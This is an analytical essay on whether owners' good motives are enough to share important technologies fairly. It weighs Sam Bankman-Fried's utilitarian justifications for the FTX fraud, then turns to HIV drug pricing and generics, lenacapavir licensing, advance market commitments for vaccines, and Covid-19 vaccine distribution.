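| Rounds | Expected value | Chance that anything is left | Value if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | about 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 |

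A risk-neutral maximiser accepts the first round because it raises the expected value from 1 to 1.02. Each later round raises it by another 2%, so the maximiser never has a reason to stop. But a player who never stops is certain to lose everything, which is worse than not playing. The player could commit in advance to stopping after ten rounds, but any larger number would have a higher expected value.

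Utilitarians can refuse the game if they want to maximise average rather than total well-being, because a second Earth just like the first leaves the average unchanged. Others can value total well-being but be cautious about risking it. If they value each total at its square root, one round is worth 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for declining, and they would refuse any chance of doubling below about 71%. But such caution can also block a gamble that everyone affected would rather take.

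Even a risk-neutral utilitarian has reason to distrust the odds. If the true chance of winning a double-or-nothing bet is 49%, each round lowers the expected value by 2%, and ten rounds reduce it to about 82% of the original stake. Few people can estimate the odds of a business venture, let alone the fate of the world, precisely enough to tell 49% from 51%.

Altruism can also lead someone to take bigger risks with money. A selfish billionaire has little use for a second billion, so he would not stake the first on a 51% chance of getting it, but a donor who thinks the second billion would save almost as many lives as the first might take that bet. Bankman-Fried told the podcast host Patel in 2022 that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among the most successful "and maybe least successful". This reasoning applies to a donor's own fortune, but a utilitarian who bets customers'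 savings also has to count the customers' losses.

### Did utilitarianism cause the fraud?

Ellison's testimony is the main evidence that it did. According to Fortune (2023), she told the jury that Bankman-Fried thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into his utilitarianism, and that his views slowly changed hers. She testified under a cooperation agreement and had reason to shift the blame, but her account fits what he had told Cowen about turning things into numbers and picking the biggest number.

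Utilitarianism could appear to permit theft. For example, if well-being rises with the logarithm of income, stealing a dollar from someone who earns $100,000 a year raises expected well-being as long as the dollar has more than a 1% chance of reaching someone who earns $1,000 a year.

Most utilitarians would reply that this sum leaves out most of the harm. Losing one's life savings is far worse than losing the same amount a dollar at a time from a large income. Discovery of the theft ruins the charities that rely on the thief and makes people distrust honest donors. On this view, Bankman-Fried misapplied the theory, because a huge fraud predictably does more harm than good. But this reply depends on the fraud being likely to come out or fail, so it is weaker against someone who is sure of keeping it secret. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that Kaplan believed Bankman-Fried had considered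 the risk of getting caught and taken it anyway.

At the sentencing, Sam Bankman-Fried's lawyer said his client made decisions "with math in his head" rather than malice in his heart. The prosecutor answered that Bankman-Fried would then do it again if he thought the math justified it, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024).

Bankman-Fried may never have believed in utilitarianism. According to Futurism, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper asked him by message days after the collapse whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front", and he said yes. He added that this was not all of it, and later said that he had been talking about how companies polish their image. Kaplan thought that he wanted political power. Fortune (2024) reports that he spent over $93 million on political donations and once gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president. But a sincere utilitarian might also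 want power, for example to get governments to prepare for pandemics. His conduct therefore cannot show whether he was sincere, and his own statements cannot either, because he lied to customers and may also have lied to Piper.

Fraud also does not require a philosophy, since Bernard Madoff cheated investors for decades without one. Whatever Bankman-Fried's motives were, he could move the deposits because he controlled both the exchange and its biggest borrower, and nobody independent monitored the account between them. A working board might have stopped him, though Enron's distinguished directors failed to stop the fraud there.

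Poor governance better explains how he was able to take the money than why he wanted to. His professed values may also have made the governance worse, because they gave people a reason to trust him. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a model of how to do good through an ambitious career, and withdrew the endorsement only after FTX failed.

### Firm rules for people who calculate badly

The philosopher R. M. Hare offered utilitarians a way to avoid such disasters without giving up their theory. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple, firm principles, such as telling the truth, and feel guilty if they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to decide what to do when two of them conflict. A being with perfect knowledge and no bias, which Hare called an archangel,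 could use utilitarian reasoning for every decision. Humans make mistakes, especially in their own favour, so they usually do more good by keeping to the principles.

Suppose that founders who sincerely believe a fraud is worthwhile are right one time in ten, and that the fraud brings a benefit of 5 when they are right and a loss of 1 when they are wrong. Acting on these beliefs produces an average loss of 0.4 (0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1), while never committing fraud produces 0. A rule against fraud is better, even though it sometimes forgoes a large benefit, because the founders cannot tell which of their beliefs are correct.

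Bankman-Fried followed a rule like this about food. He told Cowen that he did not object in principle to eating animals that had lived happy lives, but that judging each meal separately had been too confusing, so he ate no meat at all. If Ellison was right, he had no equally firm rule about honesty.

Hare's account is a good defence of utilitarianism as a theory, but it implies that a decision-maker who cares about everyone also needs honest habits that hold even when breaking them seems worthwhile. Such habits are hard to keep for someone who regards honesty as a tool and believes that the future of civilisation is at stake. The law forbids fraud whether or not someone has these habits. Kaplan told the jury that "no amount of honest belief" that victims would benefit in the end could excuse deliberate deception.

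### Williams's objection to a utilitarian elite

Sidgwick accepted that, for a utilitarian, it may be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to recommend openly. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought this exposed a serious fault. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he used the term "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, for an arrangement in which an elite knows the utilitarian reasons for society's rules and everyone else simply obeys the rules. Because the elite cannot be open about its reasons, the people it governs cannot challenge them.

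Hare's theory puts both levels into the same person, so it does not need an elite. Williams doubted that this worked any better. He argued that someone who sees their own honesty as a useful device will find it hard to be committed to honesty in the way that makes it useful.

Bankman-Fried fits Williams's description only in part, because he was open about his ethics but kept the accounts secret. He publicly defended Cowen's gamble months before FTX failed. A few colleagues knew that Alameda was spending deposits, while customers heard that their money was safe. Knowing his philosophy did not help customers, because they could not see how he was applying it. Bentham would have made him publish his accounts and given someone else the power to dismiss him.

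### Entrusting a technology to a well-meaning owner

FTX is a counterexample to the sufficiency claim only if Bankman-Fried was sincere. If he wasn't, then experienced donors and a charity that specialises in ethical careers misjudged him, and people looking for a trustworthy owner for a new medicine might do no better. Either way, someone other than the owner must be able to inspect the accounts, block a transaction and remove the owner.

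Honesty and good judgement would still not guarantee that the technology reached the people who need it. Suppose the seller in the earlier pricing example earns to give, donating all the profit, and believes, perhaps correctly, that a dollar of donations does 100 times as much good as a dollar of buyers' gains. The seller's weight on buyers is then 0.01 and the price is 59.8, almost what a selfish monopolist would charge. About 40 people buy the product, compared with 80 if it were sold at cost. The donations help strangers elsewhere, and a utilitarian may approve, but the 40 people who would have bought only at the lower price don't get the product.

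Anyone who wants those 40 people to have the product should therefore ask for a binding limit on the price before handing over control. An owner who already intends to charge 20 gives up little by agreeing. An owner who wants to stay free to find a better use for the money may be sincere, but the price buyers face will then depend on the owner's next calculation.

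## HIV medicines: pressure, patents and generic competition

The companies that owned the first effective HIV medicines never promised to sell them cheaply in poor countries, and at first they did not. Yet about 32 million people now take such medicines, most of them in Africa.

In 1996 doctors learned that a combination of antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying, could turn a fatal infection into a chronic one. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011), a history by participants, reports that in 2000 a year's treatment still cost $10,000 to $15,000, and only about one in a thousand Africans with HIV could get it. When it was published, Ellen 't Hoen was running the Medicines Patent Pool, which arranges for other companies to make patented drugs cheaply.

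### One price for the whole world

Companies charged similar prices for HIV medicines everywhere because they feared that lower prices elsewhere would undercut their sales in rich countries, according to *Access to Drugs for Treatment of Noncommunicable Diseases*. Relative to average income, the drugs cost more in South Africa in 1998 than in Sweden or the United States.

Suppose a company makes $1 billion a year in profit from a drug in rich countries and could make another $5 million by selling it cheaply in Africa. Smugglers might resell the cheap pills in rich countries, or American politicians might ask why their voters pay more. If the company expects to lose even 1% of its rich-country profit as a result, it would lose $10 million to gain $5 million. It will refuse to sell cheaply, even if its managers want to help African patients.

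New trade rules were also about to make such prices harder to avoid. TRIPS, a 1994 agreement on intellectual property, required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to grant 20-year patents in every field of technology, including medicine. Many countries had never allowed patents on medicines. India had excluded them in 1970, so its companies could legally copy foreign drugs, but it had to change its law by 2005.

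### The lawsuit and Cipla's offer

In 1997 South Africa amended its medicines law to make cheaper drugs available. Early the next year 41 drug companies and their trade association sued Nelson Mandela's government, arguing that the amendments violated the constitution and TRIPS. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African group of people with HIV and their supporters, intervened in the case in early 2001. Protests spread around the world, and in April the companies dropped the suit.

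The companies had reason to do this even if they cared no more about South Africans than before. South Africa was a small market, and the case was damaging the companies' reputation in the countries where they made most of their money.

Five companies had already promised discounts in May 2000, but they negotiated them country by country and seldom published the results. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla publicly offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, when the patent holders' lowest published price for the same drugs was about $1,000. Bentham's court of public opinion depends on published information, and Cipla's offer gave the public a price to compare with the patent holders' prices.

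Yusuf Hamied, who ran Cipla, presented the offer as humanitarian, and he may well have meant it, but it was also a way into a large new market. By 2008, generic medicines (copies made by companies other than the original maker) accounted for 95% by volume of the HIV drugs that international donors paid for, and most came from India.

Yale University gave way for a different reason. It held the patent on the HIV drug stavudine, which it had licensed to Bristol Myers Squibb. In South Africa, the branded drug cost 34 times as much as a generic version that the patent blocked. After students and researchers protested, Yale renegotiated the licence so that developing countries could get the generic.

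### What rivals do to a price

The earlier pricing example shows why more sellers mean lower prices. A single firm with a cost of 20 charged 60. Now suppose that n firms make the product, and that each decides how much to produce on the assumption that the others will not change their output. Each firm makes 80/(n + 1) units, and the price is

p = (100 + 20n)/(n + 1).

Two firms bring the price down to 46.7, six to 31.4 and twenty to 23.8. A single seller would choose the same prices as n firms if it put a weight of w = 1 − 1/n on buyers' gains. Two selfish rivals serve buyers as well as one seller who values a dollar of buyers' gains at half a dollar of profit, and six do as well as a seller with a weight of about 0.83. The firms do this without intending to, because each sells a little more to raise its own profit and ignores the damage that the lower price does to its rivals. If the firms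 undercut one another's prices instead, two may be enough to push the price close to 20.

Generic makers can also charge less because they did not pay to discover the drug. Indian generic companies also made treatment easier to follow by putting three HIV drugs into one pill. In rich countries, three companies held the patents on those drugs, and any one of them could block the combination.

### Compulsory and voluntary licences

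A generic maker needs a licence to make a patented medicine. With a compulsory licence, a government lets another company make the medicine without the patent owner's consent, in return for "adequate remuneration" under TRIPS. With a voluntary licence, the owner agrees and can choose who makes the medicine, where they sell it and what royalty they pay.

Rich countries had used compulsory licences for decades. Canada issued 613 of them for medicines between 1969 and 1992. Poorer countries feared that the United States and others would punish them through trade if they did the same. At Doha in November 2001, WTO members declared that countries could and should interpret TRIPS in a way that protects public health. The declaration mostly confirmed rights that governments already had, but it made retaliation harder to defend.

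The threat of a compulsory licence can lower prices even if the government never issues one. Suppose a government in the pricing example threatens to license generic makers at a royalty of 1 per unit. If competition pushed the price down to their cost of 21, including the royalty, they would sell 79 units and the patent owner would receive 79 in royalties. An owner who takes the threat seriously does better to cut its own price to 22 and earn a profit of 156. The government may accept this slightly higher price to avoid a legal fight.

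Companies responded to such threats. GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim expanded their voluntary licences in South Africa to settle a complaint to the competition authority. By 2010, as 't Hoen and colleagues report, 17 low- and middle-income countries had issued compulsory licences or similar orders for HIV drugs, and more than 60 had used an exception in TRIPS to buy generics.

Brazil was one of the 17. Its government ran a free treatment programme that supplied 17 drugs, and at one point three patented ones took up 75% of the drug budget. Brazilian patients could vote, which gave their government a self-interested reason to fight for lower prices, the kind of reason Bentham's Code relies on. Many poorer countries had no factories to license. In 2003 the WTO created a procedure for exporting medicines to them under compulsory licences, but 't Hoen and colleagues consider the procedure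 deeply flawed.

### Who paid

Most patients in Africa could not afford even $350 a year. Two new funders paid much of the difference. The Global Fund, which pools donations to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, began work in 2002. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed PEPFAR, an American programme to spend $15 billion on AIDS abroad over five years.

Bush called PEPFAR "a work of mercy", and also told Congress that the cost of the drugs had fallen from $12,000 a year to under $300. Competition among generic makers had driven down the price. At $12,000, $1 million buys a year's drugs for 83 people, and at $300 it buys them for more than 3,300. A taxpayer who would give $300 but not $12,000 to keep a stranger alive for a year could start supporting the programme without becoming any kinder.

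PEPFAR mostly bought brand-name drugs at first. Generics rose from 15% of its HIV drug purchases in 2005 to 89% in 2008, and the switch saved it an estimated $323 million over four years.

| Year | Price of a year's treatment | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $10,000–15,000 | Patent holders |
| Early 2001 | about $1,000 | Patent holders, lowest published price |
| Early 2001 | $350 | Cipla |
| About 2010 | $67 | Cheapest generic |
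| 2023 | just under $45 | Generic makers, newer drugs |

The prices up to 2010 come from 't Hoen and colleagues, and the Global Fund announced the last price in August 2023. The drugs in the combination changed over time, so the table compares the cost of standard treatment rather than the cost of one product.

Treatment spread as the price fell. These estimates are from *Global HIV statistics* (2026) by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS.

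| Year | People on treatment | AIDS-related deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7.6 million | 1.3 million |
| 2015 | 16.8 million | 940,000 |
| 2020 | 26.3 million | 720,000 |
| 2025 | 32.1 million | 570,000 |

Deaths peaked at 2.1 million in 2004. Some of the later decline came from fewer people catching HIV, which treatment helped bring about by making people less likely to pass on the virus. Treatment coverage is still uneven. In 2025, 78% of all people with HIV were on treatment, but only 55% of children with HIV were.

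Low prices and foreign money could help only if officials were willing to use them. South Africa won its case in 2001, but President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and the public health system began providing full treatment only in 2004. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. Mbeki had no financial interest in withholding the drugs, and neither competition nor kindness would have corrected his false belief.

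### Patents on the newer drugs

When India began granting patents on medicines in 2005, campaigners feared that newer HIV drugs would stay expensive. The Medicines Patent Pool, which opened in 2010, was one response. Patent holders license their drugs to the Pool, and generic makers then produce them for developing countries, usually paying a royalty. Having many licences in one place also makes it easier to combine different companies' drugs in one pill. Taking part is voluntary, and the first licence came from a public body, the US National Institutes of Health.

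Companies followed, including ViiV Healthcare, which licensed dolutegravir in 2014. The drug later became part of the standard first treatment in most poor countries, and the $45 combination in the table contains it. The price rise that campaigners feared therefore did not happen for the most widely used treatment, at least in the countries the licences cover.

### Did anyone have to be unselfish?

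The patent holders' conduct can be explained without any change in their motives. They cut prices when a rival exposed them, licensed their drugs when authorities challenged them and dropped a lawsuit that was hurting their reputation. HIV treatment is therefore good evidence against the claim that patent holders' motives must change for powerful technologies to be shared fairly.

Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the people who changed the companies' incentives. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011) credits a coalition of health workers, activists, academics and people with HIV. Many of the activists needed the drugs themselves, but each would have gained from a lower price whether or not they marched, so a purely selfish patient would have left the marching to others. Zackie Achmat, a founder of the Treatment Action Campaign who had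 HIV, risked his life by refusing antiretroviral drugs until the public health system would provide them.

Taxpayers in donor countries also received little in return for their money, although some politicians thought AIDS threatened the stability of whole regions. The companies did not have to become less self-interested because enough other people were willing to make sacrifices for strangers, much as Bentham's Code needed an unusually devoted author.

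### Do weaker patents mean fewer new medicines?

Drug companies object that high prices pay for research, including the many projects that fail. If governments override patents whenever a drug becomes important, they argue, investors will put their money elsewhere and future patients will have fewer new medicines.

How much this matters depends on how much money the companies lose. Suppose the firm in the pricing example earns 1,600 in rich countries and could earn another 30 in poor ones. If generic makers take the business in poor countries, the firm will still develop any product that costs less than 1,600 to develop. The only products lost are those that would have cost between 1,600 and 1,630.

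Drug research does respond to revenue. Pierre Dubois and colleagues estimated in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015) that a 10% larger market leads to about 2.3% more new drugs. Africa accounted for about 1% of world drug sales around 2000, so by this estimate, losing all those sales would have reduced the number of new drugs by roughly 0.2%.

Stronger patents in poor countries have not brought much research on the diseases common there either. In *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS* (2012), Margaret Kyle and Anita McGahan found that patent protection in rich countries was associated with more research, but that new patent protection in developing countries did not lead to more work on the diseases most common there. 't Hoen and colleagues point out that only 20 of the 1,556 new drugs marketed between 1975 and 2004 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis.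 Patents on such drugs were worth little because the patients had little money.

Unlike diseases found mainly in poor countries, HIV also affected people in rich countries, whose payments made research worthwhile. The industry's argument for patents is stronger in rich countries and in middle-income countries such as Brazil and China, where sales are larger. It would also be stronger if low prices in Africa led American voters to demand the same prices. The evidence supports letting generic makers supply the poorest countries, but not abolishing drug patents everywhere.

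### Lenacapavir

Gilead Sciences, an American company, sells lenacapavir itself in the US but lets generic makers supply many poorer countries. The drug is an injection that people take twice a year to avoid catching HIV, and in trials it prevented nearly all infections. Its US list price is $28,218 a year, according to ABC News' *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income countries* (2026). In 2024, before any regulator had approved the drug for prevention, Gilead gave six generic makers royalty-free licences to sell it in 120 low- and middle-income countries.

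In September 2025 two of the six makers, Hetero and Dr. Reddy's, agreed to charge about $40 a year, roughly one seven-hundredth of the US price and about the same as daily preventive pills. Outside funding, as well as competition, led to this price. The O'Neill Institute (2025) reports that the Gates Foundation gave Hetero money upfront and guaranteed how much it would sell, while Unitaid, a global health agency, and its partners backed Dr. Reddy's.

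US regulators tentatively approved Dr. Reddy's generic lenacapavir in November 2026, and the first generic doses reached Zambia that month, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). This was about 17 months after the United States approved Gilead's version. Unitaid says new medicines often take a decade or more to become widely available in poorer countries.

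Gilead probably gave up little profit in most of the 120 countries, where few people could have paid a high price, and it avoided a repeat of the fights over treatment. The 2024 licences excluded Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Peru, where it could make more money, even though volunteers in all four had taken part in one of the drug's main trials. UNAIDS estimates that about 140,000 people in Latin America caught HIV in 2025. The excluded countries can still bargain with Gilead or issue compulsory licences, as Brazil did for an earlier HIV drug.

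Gilead also promised to supply up to two million people at no profit until generic makers could meet demand, but it kept the price secret. i-Base, a British HIV treatment charity, quotes the campaign group Health GAP as calling this a "global regime" of price secrecy. Outsiders cannot check the no-profit claim without knowing the price and Gilead's costs. In April 2026 the Global Fund and the US government raised the target to three million people by 2028, according to Reuters' *Global Fund expands commitment to improve access to HIV drug* (2026).

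Far fewer people have received lenacapavir so far. aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* reports that nearly 66,000 people in nine African countries had started on the drug by mid-2026. South Africa alone had reached 55,123 people by 7 September, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). The Clinton Health Access Initiative, one of Unitaid's partners, estimates that 20 million people worldwide need preventive drugs.

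### When the payers withdraw

Lenacapavir became affordable just as governments were cutting aid. After the United States reduced its support, international funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, the largest drop in almost two decades. UNAIDS had warned that the American cuts might cause 4 million deaths and 6 million additional infections by 2029 (CPTV, *UNAIDS report warns HIV progress at risk*).

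Deaths did not rise in 2025. Affected countries increased their own HIV spending by 4%, and the number of people on treatment grew by 2.7%, compared with about 4% in a typical earlier year. Governments protected treatment before prevention, and aid cuts left 446,000 fewer people on preventive drugs, according to Euronews' *Aid cuts leave 446,000 fewer people on HIV prevention drugs, UN warns* (2026). That is several times the number who had started on lenacapavir by the middle of the year. New infections appeared to fall slightly in 2025, but Rigby, a Reuters journalist, reports that testing dropped by 22% in some badly affected countries, so some infections may have gone uncounted.

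The United States also limits where its remaining money goes. In November 2025 a US official said that the government did not plan to fund lenacapavir for South Africa, and that South Africa should pay for its own people (Michigan Public, 2025). The patent no longer blocks access in most of the poorest countries, but someone still has to decide to buy the drug. At $40 per person, supplying all 20 million people who need protection would cost $800 million a year, before testing and clinics. That is less than 5% of the $17.6 billion available for HIV programmes in low- and middle-income countries in 2025.

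## Vaccines for poor countries: guaranteed payments and voluntary pledges

Guaranteed sales helped make generic lenacapavir cheap. About 15 years earlier, donors used a much larger guarantee to get a pneumonia vaccine to children in poor countries. When Covid-19 arrived, poor countries had to rely more on promises from companies, universities and rich governments.

### Why companies build too few vaccine factories

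A vaccine maker has to build a factory before it knows what buyers will pay. Suppose a factory costs $300 million and can make 30 million doses a year for ten years, at $2 a dose for materials and labour. The factory adds $1 to the cost of each dose, so the company needs a price of $3. But once the factory exists, the company would rather sell at $2.50 than leave it idle, and a large buyer can push the price down that low. A company that expects this won't build the factory, even though the buyer would have paid $3. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

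An advance market commitment fixes the payment before the company invests. Donors sign a binding promise to top up the price of a vaccine that meets certain standards, and the company accepts a limit on what it can charge. Michael Kremer, who had earlier proposed the patent auctions, developed the idea with Rachel Glennerster in *Strong Medicine* (2004). They were thinking of diseases that had no vaccine yet, such as malaria. The donors would pay nothing if nobody invented one.

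### The pneumococcal commitment

The first target was pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. It was an easier target because companies already sold a vaccine in rich countries and were completing trials of versions that covered the strains common in poor ones. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

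Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who helped to design the scheme, explain its rules in *Advance Market Commitments*. Gavi expected the 73 eligible countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised X million doses a year for ten years earned a share of X/200 of the fund. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million, so each earned

30/200 × $1.5 billion = $225 million,

or 15% of the fund. Gavi paid this as an extra $3.50 on each of the company's early doses, which used up the $225 million after about 64 million doses. The company therefore received $7 a dose at first and no more than $3.50 afterwards. Over the full 300 million doses, the subsidy averages 75 cents each.

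Dividing the fund in proportion to promised capacity gives companies a reason to build large factories. A company that promises 30 million doses a year never gets more than $225 million of the $1.5 billion. If the donors had instead added $3.50 to every dose until the money ran out, a single supplier would eventually have collected the whole fund. A larger factory would only have brought the money in sooner, in about 2 years at 200 million doses a year rather than about 14 years at 30 million.

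### Lives saved and money overspent

Gavi reports that 60 of the countries it supported had introduced the vaccine by the end of 2019. Nearly half of the children in eligible countries were receiving the full course by 2018, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives.

Donors might have bought some of this vaccine anyway. To estimate what the commitment added, Kremer and colleagues compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. In Gavi countries, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The scheme's own designers chose this single comparison, and the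 two vaccines may have differed in other ways that affected how fast they spread.

The money could not make governments adopt the vaccine. India, which has by far the most children of any eligible country, began vaccinating only in 2017, at first in just five states. Stop Pneumonia's *Pneumococcal Vaccine Scorecard* (2025) estimates that 90% coverage by 2030 would save another 120,000 children's lives in 20 countries. Four of those countries, including China and Egypt, had not yet introduced the vaccine.

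Campaigners objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that a donor who offers too little may get no vaccine at all. They estimate that each dose adds 0.063 years of healthy life, or about 23 days. Cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 would save $1.50 a dose. If donors can buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, the average income per person in the eligible countries in 2009, then $1.50 buys about eight hours. Eight hours is about 1.5% of 23 days, so the lower price is worth offering only if the risk that companies refuse it is below about 1.5%.

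This result depends heavily on what else donors could do with the money. If they could buy a healthy year elsewhere for $150, they should offer $2 as long as the risk of refusal is below about 25%. Some programmes cost that little or less, including this one, which bought a healthy year for about $83 at the initial prices.

The donors probably overpaid somewhat. Both companies kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90, although one probably had much higher costs than the other. The Serum Institute of India, whose version qualified in 2019, reportedly charges $2. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less. Cohen might call the excess a ransom, but lower-income countries in the Americas that bought the vaccine outside the scheme paid $12 or more a dose.

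As with the lump sum in the pricing example, the suppliers could be selfish, but someone had to be willing to pay. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) assume "an altruistic donor" who bargains on a poor country's behalf. Self-interest can still influence which vaccine the donor chooses. A commitment for a disease with no vaccine yet might do more good, but companies with a nearly finished vaccine have more reason to lobby, and politicians prefer results while they are in office.

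### Paying for health instead of doses

The philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis proposed the Health Impact Fund (2008), which would not require donors to choose a disease. Governments would contribute about $6 billion a year. A company could register any new medicine with the fund if it agreed to sell it everywhere at roughly the cost of making and distributing it. For ten years, the company would then receive a share of the money equal to that medicine's share of the health gains from all registered medicines.

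If registered medicines add 20 million years of healthy life in one year, and one medicine accounts for 2 million of them, its maker gets a tenth of the fund, or $600 million. The maker earns $300 for each healthy year, whether the patient is a banker in Zurich or a farm labourer in Malawi. A company that wanted only money would therefore have a reason to count everyone's health equally, as a utilitarian would.

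Like Bentham's charge for each prisoner's death, the payment depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Someone would have to estimate how long patients would have lived without the medicine, often in countries with poor health records, and companies would have a reason to exaggerate the medicine's benefit. Governments have never funded the scheme.

### Oxford's promise and AstraZeneca's pledge

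Covid-19 created a different problem, because rich and poor countries wanted the same vaccines at the same time. In April 2020 Oxford University said it would let any manufacturer make its vaccine without paying royalties. Adrian Hill, who directed the institute developing it, told The New York Times that he didn't believe there should be exclusive licences in a pandemic. Within weeks, Oxford gave exclusive rights to the drug company AstraZeneca.

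The Gates Foundation had urged Oxford to find a large partner, according to KFF Health News' *They Pledged to Donate Rights to Their COVID Vaccine*. Oxford needed help because a university cannot run factories on several continents. The University of Oxford's *Next steps towards broad and equitable global access* reports that by June AstraZeneca had arranged capacity for two billion doses, and the Serum Institute had agreed to make one billion for poorer countries. An open licence would also have allowed such partnerships, but AstraZeneca may have insisted on exclusivity.

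AstraZeneca pledged to make no profit during the pandemic. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford vaccine reaches one billion doses released*, the pledge would last "in perpetuity" for low- and middle-income countries. But the company kept the details of its contracts and costs confidential. In *MSF calls AstraZeneca honor no profit pricing promise COVID-19 vaccine*, Doctors Without Borders complained that the terms allowed profits of 20% and let AstraZeneca declare the pandemic over as early as July 2021. In January 2021 South Africa agreed to pay the Serum Institute $5.25 a dose, more than twice the European Union's price.

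In November 2021, AstraZeneca announced that it would start taking a modest profit on new orders but keep supplying poorer countries at cost. The WHO did not end the Covid-19 emergency until May 2023. Still, AstraZeneca and its partners released more than 2.5 billion doses in 2021, and about two-thirds went to low- and lower-middle-income countries.

Moderna and Pfizer charged rich countries much more. The US government paid almost all of the research costs of Moderna's vaccine, nearly $1 billion, and then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, or $15 each. Moderna told investors that it might charge up to $37 for smaller orders. Pfizer charged the United States $19.50 and offered its lowest prices to the poorest countries. The New York Times reported that by October 2021, about 1 million of Moderna's doses and 8.4 million of Pfizer's had gone to low-income countries. AstraZeneca's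 promise therefore seems to have made some difference to who got its vaccine, though the vaccine was also easier to store and Indian factories could make it cheaply.

### Who got the first doses

In the earlier pricing example, a lower price meant more people got the product, because the firm could always make another unit. In early 2021, vaccine makers could not make extra doses on demand. Suppose factories can produce 100 doses this year, rich countries order 80 in the summer, and poor countries try to order 60 in the winter. The poor countries get 20 at any price. A seller that cares about them can help only by changing who is served first, but by winter it has already signed contracts with the rich countries.

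Rich countries ordered early. Anthony So and Joshua Woo reported in the *BMJ* that governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine by mid-November 2020. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved 51% of those doses.

COVAX, which the WHO, Gavi and other agencies set up in April 2020, was supposed to prevent this. It planned to deliver up to 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. According to Gavi, 950 million would be free for poorer countries, up to 950 million would go to countries that paid for their own, and the rest would go to people such as refugees. COVAX used an advance market commitment, so it did not depend only on companies' goodwill. But an evaluation on Gavi's website found that COVAX could not raise cash immediately in 2020 and lacked market power early in the pandemic.

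COVAX then lost its main early supplier. In March 2021, as infections surged at home, India stopped large-scale vaccine exports. The Serum Institute had sent COVAX 28 million doses, and COVAX had expected up to 90 million more in March and April. Deliveries to COVAX resumed only in November. AstraZeneca had made a pledge and the Serum Institute had signed a contract, but neither could export doses that the Indian government wanted to keep. Indian ministers answered to Indian voters but not to the people abroad waiting for those doses, a gap that Bentham's Code also left.

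By 30 December 2021, COVAX had delivered roughly 910 million doses, about a third of them in December alone, according to Press Herald's *Covax facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). Itad, a consultancy that evaluated COVAX, counts 833 million doses for low- and middle-income countries, close to the target of 950 million. But these totals don't show how late the doses came, and a dose that arrived on 30 December was too late to protect anyone in 2021. About 60% of the deliveries were donations, which depended on richer governments deciding they had doses to spare.

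COVAX ran until 2023 and delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries (Itad, *Lessons from COVAX*, 2026). Gavi estimates that it helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths (Health Policy Watch, *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths*).

### What the delay cost

In *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, and would have prevented about 600,000 more if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. In *Nature Medicine*, Sam Moore and colleagues (2022) estimated that sharing vaccines equitably would have prevented 1.3 million more deaths. The second estimate is higher partly because it assumes much more sharing.

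Both estimates come from models, and many poor countries recorded only a fraction of their Covid-19 deaths. The calculations also assume that health services could have given the extra injections. Itad found that weak political commitment slowed vaccination in some countries, so earlier deliveries alone might not have prevented all of these deaths.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to settle, before the next emergency, how countries would share vaccines. The agreement would require participating manufacturers to sign contracts with the WHO (text in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic, each manufacturer would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them. It would have to donate at least 10% of its output and reserve the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute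 them according to risk and need.

People around the world received about 9.25 billion vaccine doses in 2021. A 20% share for the WHO would have been 1.85 billion doses, about twice what COVAX delivered, and the WHO would have received its share from the start. But low- and lower-middle-income countries have about half the world's people, so even 20% would leave them far short of an equal share.

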